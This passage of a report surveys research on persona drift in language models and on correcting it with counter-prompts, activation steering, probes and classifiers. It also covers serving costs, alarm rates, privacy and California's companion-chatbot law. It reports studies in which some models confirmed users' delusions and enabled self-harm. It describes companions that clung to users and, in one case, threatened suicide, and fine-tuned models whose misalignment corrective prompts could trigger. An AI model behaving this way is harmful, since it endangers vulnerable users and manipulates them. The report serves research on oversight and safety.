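The first comparison used four strict formats unrelated to bash: a CSV table, a short YAML file, a JSON object, and a list of words in reverse order and capitals. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1% of the time after a session with no correction, 90.2% with the A-anchor, and 89.4% with the unit conversions. The 0.8-point difference between the last two could easily be due to chance (95% interval −3.8 to 5.6).

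A few lines about kilometres fixed the formatting just as well as the A-anchor did, though only the A-anchor reminded the model who it was supposed to be. Most of the failures were correct answers wrapped in unwanted code markers, and a recent example of a bare answer is enough to discourage those. An operator who had tested only the A-anchor could easily have concluded that the formatting improved because the assistant persona had returned.

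On the coding questions, the content did matter. These are Sonnet 5's average scores over ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| A-anchor | 2.91 |
| The A-anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unit conversions produced 0.46 points of the A-anchor's 1.37-point gain, or about a third. The rest came from the A-anchor's content, which resembles an answer key. Giving its instructions once before the session and again just before the question worked at least as well and used about 160 tokens.

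In a further experiment, a coding session lowered Qwen 3 32B's projection on the Assistant Axis published by Lu and colleagues, and the team then steered the model along that axis. The projection recovered as the steering got stronger, but the judge's scores fell slightly. The model's internal position and the manner of its answers can apparently change separately, which makes it harder to speak of restoring a persona. The team didn't measure how the A-anchor affects the projection, so an operator who inserts it in response to a low projection should measure the projection again afterwards.

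### Six conditions for a simulated student

Leins and colleagues compared corrections with each other. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms, while DeepSeek played the student's friend. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, symptom level and condition, for a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The same four models rated the symptoms at seven checkpoints per conversation. Their ratings agreed closely, but no person checked them.

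The three kinds of correction differed in the amount of information they gave the model. A reflective reminder was two fixed sentences with an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. Reinjection repeated the whole persona description. For the third kind, a monitor model wrote a new instruction about the specific behaviour that had drifted. The software sent reminders and reinjections either on a fixed schedule (after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6) or whenever the score crossed the threshold. It sent behaviour-specific instructions only when the score crossed the threshold.

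| Condition | Median number of corrections | Change in score per checkpoint, after checkpoint 2 | Reduction in drift rate | Average score, first → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −2.39 | – | 27.5 → 7.6 |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | −1.86 | 22% | 26.9 → 10.9 |
| Reminder, triggered | 5 | −1.74 | 27% | 26.6 → 10.6 |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 3 | −1.56 | 35% | 26.3 → 13.2 |
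| Reinjection, triggered | 4 | −1.47 | 38% | 26.2 → 12.9 |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 3 | −0.32 | 87% | 26.6 → 18.9 |

The corrections all slowed the drift without stopping it. The 87% applies to the rate of decline after checkpoint 2, when corrections could first have an effect and the students had already lost several points. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instructions reduced the average fall in score by about 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7, which was still much better than the alternatives.

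### One correction, step by step

This example uses invented figures but follows the steps of the experiment. A student with strong symptoms scores 27.5 at the first checkpoint, and this becomes the conversation's target. At the third checkpoint, the score is 21.0. The difference of 6.5 is larger than the threshold of 4.31, so the software calls the monitor.

The monitor receives the persona description, the last four messages and a table comparing the current levels of all 18 symptoms with those at the first checkpoint. Losing things has fallen from 2.25 to 0.75 and fidgeting from 2.00 to 0.50, while interrupting has risen from 1.25 to 1.50. The monitor is prompted to find the symptoms that the student now shows too little or too much, then write two to four sentences suited to the conversation. The friend has just asked about a group project, so the monitor might write: "Mention that you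 couldn't find your notes for the project. Let yourself get restless while you tell the story, but don't interrupt any more than you have been."

The software adds this text to the student model's input as a user message that begins with "System:", which the friend never sees. The student writes one reply, perhaps about a missing folder, and the software then discards the instruction. The student writes its next reply from the transcript alone, which now includes the folder. The judges rate both replies together at the fourth checkpoint. If the score is back up to 24.5, the difference from the target is 3.0 and the software does nothing. If it is still 23.19 or lower, the monitor writes another instruction.

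### When to correct, and with what

Sending corrective messages only when a trigger fired did not work better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The difference in slope was 0.11 points per checkpoint, which could easily be chance. The trigger also did not reduce the number of messages, because the student drifted so reliably that the trigger fired four or five times in a typical conversation, compared with three messages on the schedule.

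This result provides little evidence about live services, where most conversations never go wrong. The main purpose of a trigger there would be to avoid intervening in conversations that are going well. The experiment couldn't measure that benefit because practically every conversation in it was drifting. Leins and colleagues limit the finding to the trigger they tested.

Each correction stayed in the context for only one reply, which probably weakened all of them. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between checkpoints when no corrective message came between them, and hardly changed when one did. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the 5-point figure includes the steep fall at the start. The A-anchor stayed in the context and was still working 100 messages later. Neither study tested the same correction both for one reply and as a lasting part of the context, so the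 difference could also come from the tasks.

Increasing the schedule to five corrections did not close the gap. The final scores were 13.6 for reinjection and 12.2 for reminders, well short of 18.9. The researchers ran these conversations separately, which makes the comparison rougher, but the number of messages alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of specific instructions.

Reinjection outperformed the short reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint overall. The difference was about the same for strong and moderate symptoms, but it was not statistically significant in either group alone. Compared with no correction, reminders had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms. A vague instruction to remember the persona may not be enough when the persona is subtle.

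Behaviour-specific instructions did better at both symptom levels, but it is unclear why. The monitor had the latest messages and the ratings, and it wrote new text each time, so any of these could have helped. More seriously, the test used the same 18 symptoms to guide the correction and to score the result. A student told to mention lost notes will score higher for losing things, even if the overall performance has become less convincing. The A-anchor test had the same weakness, and here there was no placebo to show how large it was.

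A monitor's score is more useful for writing the correction than for timing it. The monitor can't write the correction from a single drift score, because that score doesn't show which behaviour to name.

### Users with delusions

When a student's symptoms fade, the model is probably reverting to its default manner, so these corrections worked against post-training. Correcting a harmful persona would work with post-training, which should make it easier. On the other hand, the friend in the experiment never disputed anything, whereas a user who believes the chatbot is a god will argue.

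The clearest success with simulated users comes from Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*. They built the users from the posting histories of 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. GPT-5-nano imitated each person's style in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and small Llama and Qwen models. A classifier scored every turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

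Without correction, this score rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn, or about 0.2 over ten turns. The researchers then added the score of the user's latest message to the model's prompt before each reply. With this change, the score fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn in all three models. The models became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the users' ideas. The result held in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether the delusional language was falling. Their labels matched the experimental condition 88% of the time.

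Again, the same classifier score was used to guide the correction and to evaluate it. The classifier was trained to distinguish posts in these communities from posts on subjects such as cooking and engineering, so it partly responds to topic. A reply that changes the subject to cooking could lower the score without changing the belief. The comparison conversations had no score in the prompt, so it is also unknown whether the models used the number or would have reacted the same way to any sign that someone was checking for delusions. A placebo version with random scores would distinguish between these explanations.

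Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (*Lost in Delusion*, 2026) measured the chatbot's replies instead of the drift in language, and their results are less encouraging. They wrote 30 personas based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Over 16 turns, each simulated user went from small talk to thoughts of harming themselves or others. To isolate the effect of the delusion, the researchers included a matched version in which the user had the same distress but no delusion.

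Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open-weight models in 53% to 61%. When asked to assess the user's distress, these models identified it about as often with a delusion as without one, but they then failed to act on it. In the final phase, OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of turns, but in only 8.3% when the distress was part of a delusion.

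The researchers tested seven prompting methods on the four weaker models. In most of the methods, the model first wrote an assessment, some guidance or a summary, which the software put into the system prompt for the reply. The results are odds ratios, where a value below 1 means the bad outcome became less likely.

Prompting the model to assess the user's distress cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 times their previous level in ordinary conversations with distressed users. When the conversation involved a delusion, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as high (0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97), so the prompt had almost no effect. In one example, the model correctly identified the user's distress and then wrote a reply that enabled passive self-harm.

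Models confirmed delusions significantly less often only when they had to assess whether the user held delusional beliefs and then write guidance for their own reply. The odds ratio for this method's extra benefit in delusional conversations was 0.40. The delusion assessment alone (0.68) and a fixed safety prompt (0.60) also suggested a benefit, but neither result was statistically significant. The study didn't test the difference between 0.60 and 0.40, so it doesn't prove that the fixed prompt is worse. The fixed prompt made models more likely to direct users to help, but even the best method did not raise that rate to its level in conversations without delusions.

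Two of the other methods serve roughly as placebos, since they also added new text before every reply. Summarising the conversation made models somewhat more likely to confirm delusions, possibly because the summary repeated the delusion. Guidance without an assessment did not make models more likely to direct users to help. Extra text alone was therefore not enough here, although it had been for formatting in ContextEcho. The successful method resembles the behaviour-specific instructions of Leins and colleagues, since in both the advice was based on a diagnosis.

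The diagnosis was also the weak point, since OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns and Llama 3.1 8B reported delusions in 62% of the turns that had none. If a model doesn't recognise a delusion, its own assessment won't correct it. Leins and colleagues used a separate monitor instead. A stronger model in that role might do better, but Aquilina and colleagues did not test this. Their simulated users also reacted to each reply, so conversations under different methods soon diverged. The comparison therefore reflects whole conversations more than any single correction.

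They also found that the more consecutive replies accepted the user's premises, the less likely a model was to direct a deluded user to help (r = −0.44). When the user had no delusion, the relationship was mildly positive. This is only a correlation, but it gives a reason to correct early, before the transcript fills with agreement. It also suggests caution about the good results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, because the test conversations lasted only sixteen turns, while Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks.

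It is unclear why a score alone was enough for Shimgekar and colleagues when an assessment alone was not clearly enough for Aquilina and colleagues. An outside classifier supplied the score, whereas the weaker models had to make their own assessments. The two teams also measured different outcomes. A chatbot that answers vaguely and moves on would lower the first team's score, but the second team might still count the reply as a failure if the user needed help and it offered none.

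Researchers have given less attention to flattery that doesn't involve a delusion. The best-known attempt to correct it with a prompt is still OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o in April 2025, for which the company published no measurements.

### Models trained into a harmful persona

None of these experiments used a model that fine-tuning had made harmful. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether such a model's behaviour recovers after researchers insert a corrective message into the conversation, and the closest evidence gives reason for caution.

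Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour to training examples that show it. A model trained this way can still behave badly when certain prompts trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, these triggers included system prompts that resembled the training request in form but had the opposite meaning. An instruction to be honest could have the same effect as an instruction to lie, because the model responds to the kind of sentence it saw in training. Training on answers the model had written itself reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

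Corrective prompts often have this form. A more specific prompt is more likely to mention the subject of the bad training, and a mention can be enough to trigger misaligned answers. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Naming the drifted behaviour worked best for the simulated student, but in a model like this it might trigger the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Nobody has shown this happening with a correction, but the risk is plausible enough to test for.

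An operator who controls the weights can avoid this risk of a prompt acting as a trigger by using the kind of retraining that worked quickly for Wang and colleagues. An operator who can only send text could use ContextEcho's method, copying a few conversations with the suspect model and testing each correction against a placebo on the copies before using it on real users.

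## Costs and trade-offs of persona monitoring in production

An operator's choice of method depends first on access to the model. *Nautilus Compass*, for example, works only on text because customers of Claude or GPT-4 don't have the weights that persona vectors require. A company that owns its model, or hosts an open-weight one, can use every method in the table.

| Method | Who can use it | Added delay | Computing cost | What remains after switching it off |
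|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Anyone who can see the conversation | None if it only logs; one extra model call if the reply has to wait | From a small classifier to a second full reading of the conversation | Nothing, unless a flag led to some action |
| Probe | Model owner or host | Under a millisecond for a small probe | A few operations per token | Nothing, unless a flag led to some action |
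| Counter-prompt | Anyone who can add text to the context | Time to read the inserted text, plus a model call if a monitor writes it | Dozens to hundreds of tokens | Replies written under its influence |
| Steering | Model owner or host | About 1% to 2% in well-optimised software | A few operations per token at each steered layer | Replies and cached activations produced while it was on |

A host can pass some of its access on to customers. *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, lets users ask for activations or supply a steering vector within a request. The owner of a closed model could return a probe score with each reply without revealing the weights.

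The cheapest text-based correction, the exchange tested in *ContextEcho*, needs no monitor and adds about 78 tokens once. Leins and colleagues recommend reinjection on a fixed schedule as a simple baseline. Their behaviour-specific instructions are more effective, but the operator has to pay for models to rate the conversation and write each instruction.

### Batching and recorded computations

Reading an activation takes little computation, but getting access to it can slow down the whole service. Serving software such as vLLM, a popular open-source program, keeps models affordable by processing many conversations at once. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), handling requests in fixed batches increased throughput (tokens processed per second) 27.1-fold, and switching to vLLM increased it a further 20.5-fold. The experiment compared complete programs, so it doesn't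 show how much each feature contributed. A monitor that disables these features could still slow the service far more than its own arithmetic does.

With continuous batching, the software assembles a new batch for every forward pass. It combines tokens from prompts being processed with tokens from replies being generated, and stacks their activations in one table with a row for each token. To steer one user's conversation, the operator must change only that user's rows, whose positions can shift from pass to pass. vLLM-lens looks up where each request begins and ends in the batch, then applies the change only to the rows of the request being steered.

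CUDA graphs are another obstacle. The software uses them to record a sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU) and replay it, so that the main processor doesn't have to start each operation separately. The recording fixes the sizes and memory addresses, and research tools that run their own code between layers can't use it. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found in *OrigaMI* that steering a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the average time between tokens by 154% with one research tool, NNsight, and by 443% with another, TransformerLens. Their system, also called OrigaMI, includes the steering in the recording and added 1.2%. It stores one bit for each pairing of a request and a monitor, so the operator can choose which conversations to steer without changing the recording.

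They also measured other kinds of monitoring against ordinary vLLM:

| Addition | Cost |
|---|---|
| One probe or steering method, averaged over nine methods | 1.84% less throughput |
| Six methods at once | 9.7% less throughput |
| Reading attention weights in long conversations | 5.2% less throughput |
| A sparse autoencoder at one layer | 2.6% to 9.1% more time between tokens |
| Sparse autoencoders at five layers | 13.5% to 42.8% more time between tokens |

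Sparse autoencoders also take up memory that the server needs for conversations. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five of them occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, and the server could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50. An operator who needs only one latent, such as the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found, could approximate its score alone with about as much computation as a probe. OrigaMI can also keep an autoencoder switched off and use its memory for conversations until someone needs the autoencoder. Switching off an ordinary monitor takes microseconds, while restarting vLLM takes 28 to 60 seconds and interrupts every conversation.

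The nine methods did not include activation capping. The closest one tests a condition at layer 12 and then steers layers 15 to 23. Its overhead fell between that of a one-layer probe and that of steering every layer, so capping 8 to 16 layers would probably add a few percent at most. These measurements come from the prototype's developers, who mostly used 512-token inputs and 128-token replies. The prototype doesn't yet fully isolate one monitor's memory from another's.

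The overhead of reading attention weights also helps explain why split-softmax, a method from Kenneth Li and colleagues, has been hard to deploy. Fast attention software never stores a full table of these weights. OrigaMI recovers the large ones, but split-softmax has to rescale all of them before the model uses them.

### What standard vLLM offers

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to save activations without a plug-in, but the data are bulky. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* calculates that the activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. A probe reduces each token's activations to one number, so a live monitor should calculate that number on the GPU and send out nothing else. The first version of vLLM's feature instead writes all the activations to disk and makes other work wait while it does so.

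vLLM's built-in feature also saves activations only for the prompt. This would be enough for the reading that Arditi and Chen took at the last token before the answer, but a monitor couldn't follow a reply as the model writes it. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes a separate tool, DMI, that captures activations for both the prompt and the reply. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the built-in feature for training other models and for offline analysis, and IBM's *vLLM Hook* notes that the feature takes up memory the server could otherwise use for conversations.

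To steer a model rather than just save its activations, operators need a plug-in such as vLLM Hook, which Ko, Fang and colleagues designed to both read and change activations (*vLLM Hook v1*, 2026). The current version keeps CUDA graphs enabled by default, and its developers report only a small slowdown. They still advise operators to read and change as few internal values as possible.

### Cached context

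When a model processes a token, each layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value, which later tokens use in their attention calculations. The server keeps these in a cache, so on each new turn it has to process only the new message. Requests from different users that begin with the same system prompt can share its cached entries.

Each cache entry depends on all the text before it, so the position of a counter-prompt affects how much text the model must process. In a 20,000-token conversation, adding a 100-token reminder at the end means processing 100 more tokens, while adding it to the system prompt means processing all 20,000 again because every later entry has changed. Most of the methods that Aquilina and colleagues tested put new text into the system prompt before each reply, so a live service would have to reprocess the conversation at every turn. Anthropic avoided this by putting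 Claude's reminders at the end of the user's message.

Removing a correction after one reply, as Leins and colleagues did, requires less extra computation. The cached entries for that reply reflect the correction, so the server has to process the reply again without it.

Steering changes the keys and values that later layers store in the cache. If the operator stops steering, the old entries continue to influence new tokens until the server recomputes them. Steered and unsteered requests can't share cached entries for the same system prompt if steering starts at the prompt's first token. Starting after the prompt would let them share those entries, but steering would then leave the entries unchanged. OrigaMI also doesn't yet support different monitors for requests that share a cached prefix.

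A probe that starts in the middle of a conversation can't read cached tokens, because they don't go through the forward pass again. The operator must save earlier scores or activations, or process the text again. vLLM's built-in feature for saving activations keeps them in the same kind of memory as keys and values, so it still works when requests share a cached opening.

### How many alarms a service would get

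Even a fast and fairly accurate detector can overwhelm the people who have to act on it. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, so there are 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces:

- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alarms
- 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 false alarms

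Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is true. Spending five minutes on every alarm would require more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Suppose every flagged conversation goes to a second detector with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. The second detector keeps 810 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are true and 19 reviewers are enough. It also misses another 90 cases, for a total of 190. The Gemini cascade also sends uncertain cases to a second stage, though its stages don't have these rates.

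Assuming that the two detectors make independent errors is optimistic, because both process the same conversation and were probably trained on similar examples. Both may wrongly flag a convincing murderer written for a novel, for instance. If the second detector wrongly flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of all alarms would be true. Detectors that use different evidence should share fewer errors, such as one that reads activations and another that checks what a reply encourages the user to do. An operator can measure how often their false alarms overlap by running both on the same sample of harmless conversations.

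The invented rate of 1 in 10,000 is lower than some published estimates. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The study found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and to distort the user's actions in about 1 in 6,000. At those rates, the single detector's alarms would be correct 6.5% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. The study measured only the potential for harm, so actual harm may be rarer.

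It also matters whether the 1% applies to conversations or to messages. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each message will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. Vendors and researchers should say which rate they measured.

How many alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. Sending a 78-token reminder to 99,990 harmless conversations would add about 8 million tokens a day, which averages less than one token per conversation across the service. This could be acceptable if the reminder is mild, but locking those users out or having a stranger read their conversations would not be.

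### Fiction, companions and emotional support

False alarms would mostly affect people who use chatbots for stories or companionship. In *Coherence, Not Conformity*, a newsletter essay about AI companions, House of Solance describes users' fear that a service will flag every carefully made persona as "drift" and correct it.

A model playing a fictional character may need help staying in role. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models assigned a persona gradually lost its knowledge, style and consistency over long dialogues. In dialogues that addressed the persona directly, they also became excessively cautious. Steering such models towards the default assistant could make both problems worse.

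For an app with its own character, the operator should measure drift from that character. But this can't be the only check, because the intended character may be harmful. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into continuing conversations and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Some of this behaviour appears to serve the operator's interest in keeping users. If an operator designed its character to cling to users, a drift monitor would count the clinging as success. A check for harm therefore needs standards that the operator's persona description can't override.

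The default assistant isn't always the best persona for emotional support. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* that good advice needs more than one pleasant default manner. Someone in a crisis may need comfort, while someone making excuses may need to be challenged. A correction that always restores the same manner could help the first person but not the second.

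The evidence on companionship doesn't support a general rule against warmth. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, 2025) describes substantial possible benefits and profound possible harms. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. The companions might have caused this, but people who already feel worse may also seek them out.

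A careful reply can be warm. In an example from *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026), Claude 4 tells a user it is glad they feel understood, then encourages their friendships because "there's something irreplaceable about relationships with people". Operators could test whether a correction produces replies like this one or merely formal ones.

A correction that spoils the experience may also send users elsewhere. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* describes reports that people left Character.ai, a service for talking to fictional characters, after safety changes made its bots less compelling. It also describes a growing number of small platforms with fewer safeguards. Nobody has shown how many of those who left moved to such platforms, but a company that counts only harm on its own service would miss any harm to users who did.

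### When measures of stability disagree

Operators don't have one reliable score for character stability, even in companion apps, where it is a reasonable goal. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) introduced ANCHOR, a test of whether AI companions keep their role and remember their shared history with a user. It covers 2,008 simulated conversations with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models.

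One part of the test measures identity with a 102-item questionnaire on how much of its persona the companion has kept, and with evaluators who judge its replies turn by turn. The two measures disagreed, and questionnaire scores also varied with the model, the aspect of the persona and the choice of evaluator. A companion could therefore pass a questionnaire about its boundaries and still break them in conversation, so a questionnaire score would be a poor reason to skip checking its replies.

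Another part tests memory of the relationship with 110 multiple-choice questions. The models answered 44.4% correctly on average, but on questions about the user's state they did about as well as guessing among four options. None of the context or memory settings consistently fixed the identity or memory problems. This matters for emotional support because a companion can stay in character and still forget that the user is grieving.

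*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) found moderate correlations between outside ratings and three other measures across 75 personas. The average correlation was 0.62 for the models' descriptions of their own personality, 0.57 for scores from scenarios and 0.52 for scores from open-ended answers. Even the highest correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation in the outside ratings unexplained. The researchers use the self-descriptions only to check a model's internal consistency, since agreement between them and its behaviour may partly reflect the model's general style.

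Leins and colleagues add that a persona can be stable but wrong. Their corrections would have preserved an inaccurate or stereotyped portrait of a student with ADHD just as well as an accurate one.

### Reading private conversations

A monitor for harmful personas often has to assess the user too, because a reply that is fine for a cheerful person may be dangerous for someone with paranoid beliefs. Anthropic's study classified about 1 in 300 conversations as showing user vulnerability. These classifications help a company find failures, but they are also guesses about people's mental health, based on conversations that many of them considered private.

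Guesses about a user's character can contain errors that matter later. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's relationships with an AI companion, which lasted up to 120 days. AI systems that tried to reconstruct each person's character found much of what the person had revealed, but also added things the person hadn't revealed. Only 3.4% of a random sample of the users' messages needed anything from outside the current thread, and automatic detectors were barely better than chance at recognising when the past mattered. Labelling earlier messages as "memories" made models mention the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when it was irrelevant.

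A stored note that someone once seemed suicidal, such as one of OpenAI's safety summaries, could have the same effect.

An operator can retain less data by keeping scores instead of transcripts, since one number per reply is enough to track a slow drift in sycophancy. But checking whether an alarm was right requires the text, and so does retraining a detector. A reasonable compromise is to delete most scores quickly and keep text only from flagged conversations, with a short deadline for deleting it. Saved activations need the same protection as the transcript because the model computes them from it.

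False alarms become a privacy problem when people review them. In the invented example, reviewing every alarm from the first detector would expose 99,990 harmless conversations a day to strangers. The second detector would reduce this to about 1,000 if its errors were independent of the first's. But without human review, nobody would be there to help a user like Allan Brooks.

The choice of detector also affects who receives the conversation. Ko and colleagues contrast a probe inside the model with a separate moderation model that reads its inputs and outputs. If another company runs the moderation model, the operator has to send that company the text. A probe avoids this, but what it infers about the user is just as sensitive.

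### Whether to tell users about hidden corrections

The best argument for disclosure is that users otherwise misunderstand what has happened. Someone who confides in a companion and suddenly gets a formal reply may conclude that they said something shameful. In the single-detector example, the alarm behind that reply would be false 99 times out of 100. Often only the user could point out the mistake, but they can't do so without knowing about the correction.

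Changes to a persona can also hurt people who aren't at risk. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. According to a forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* recommends giving advance notice and explaining clearly what is changing and whether it is permanent.

The best argument against disclosure is against notifying users each time a detector fires. Someone who wants harmful help could try different wordings until the notices stopped. For every real case, about 100 people in harmless conversations would also get a notice that software had found something wrong. A message about hidden monitoring could strengthen a user's existing belief that the chatbot is sending secret signals. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology also told Straight Arrow there is little evidence that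 warning labels put people off a product.

These objections are much weaker against a public description of the system. An operator can publish what its monitors detect, what they can change, how long it keeps the data and whether people read flagged conversations, without publishing thresholds or the exact wording of reminders. Anthropic did part of this when its published prompts mentioned Claude's long-conversation reminders. Notifying individual users makes most sense when the consequence lasts beyond one reply, such as a stored note, a change of model or a review by a person. Briefly delaying notice could be justified in an emergency, but permanent secrecy would leave users no way to correct a false note about them.

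### What California requires

California's legislature has made some protections compulsory. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, some characters in video games, and simple voice-controlled speakers. The operator of a covered service must:

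- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm;
- refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service;
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and by default remind them every three hours to take a break;
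- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Most of the required messages are reminders to users. A timer can send the three-hour notice without a persona monitor, and the notice doesn't enter the model's context unless the software adds it. A companion chatbot could therefore show a teenager a notice that it is artificial and immediately tell them that it will always love them. Counter-prompting changes the model's context but may leave the user uninformed, so an operator who needs to inform users and also counter a harmful persona needs both kinds of message.

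The crisis referral is also a message to the user, but the service must detect what the user has expressed in order to send it. The law calls for "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the law firm ZwillGen thinks this means simple keyword filters are not enough. The protocol on self-harm content comes closest to a duty to correct the model. It does not specify a method, so an operator could block replies, insert instructions or steer activations.

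From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they sent and describe their protocols, without including personal information about users. The number of referrals won't measure how many were unnecessary or how many people the system missed. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law doesn't set a retention period for monitored conversations, require human review or require operators to tell users about individual hidden corrections. It also doesn't mention persona drift, delusions or emotional dependence. It would not require a crisis referral after a month of flattery like Brooks's unless the user expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
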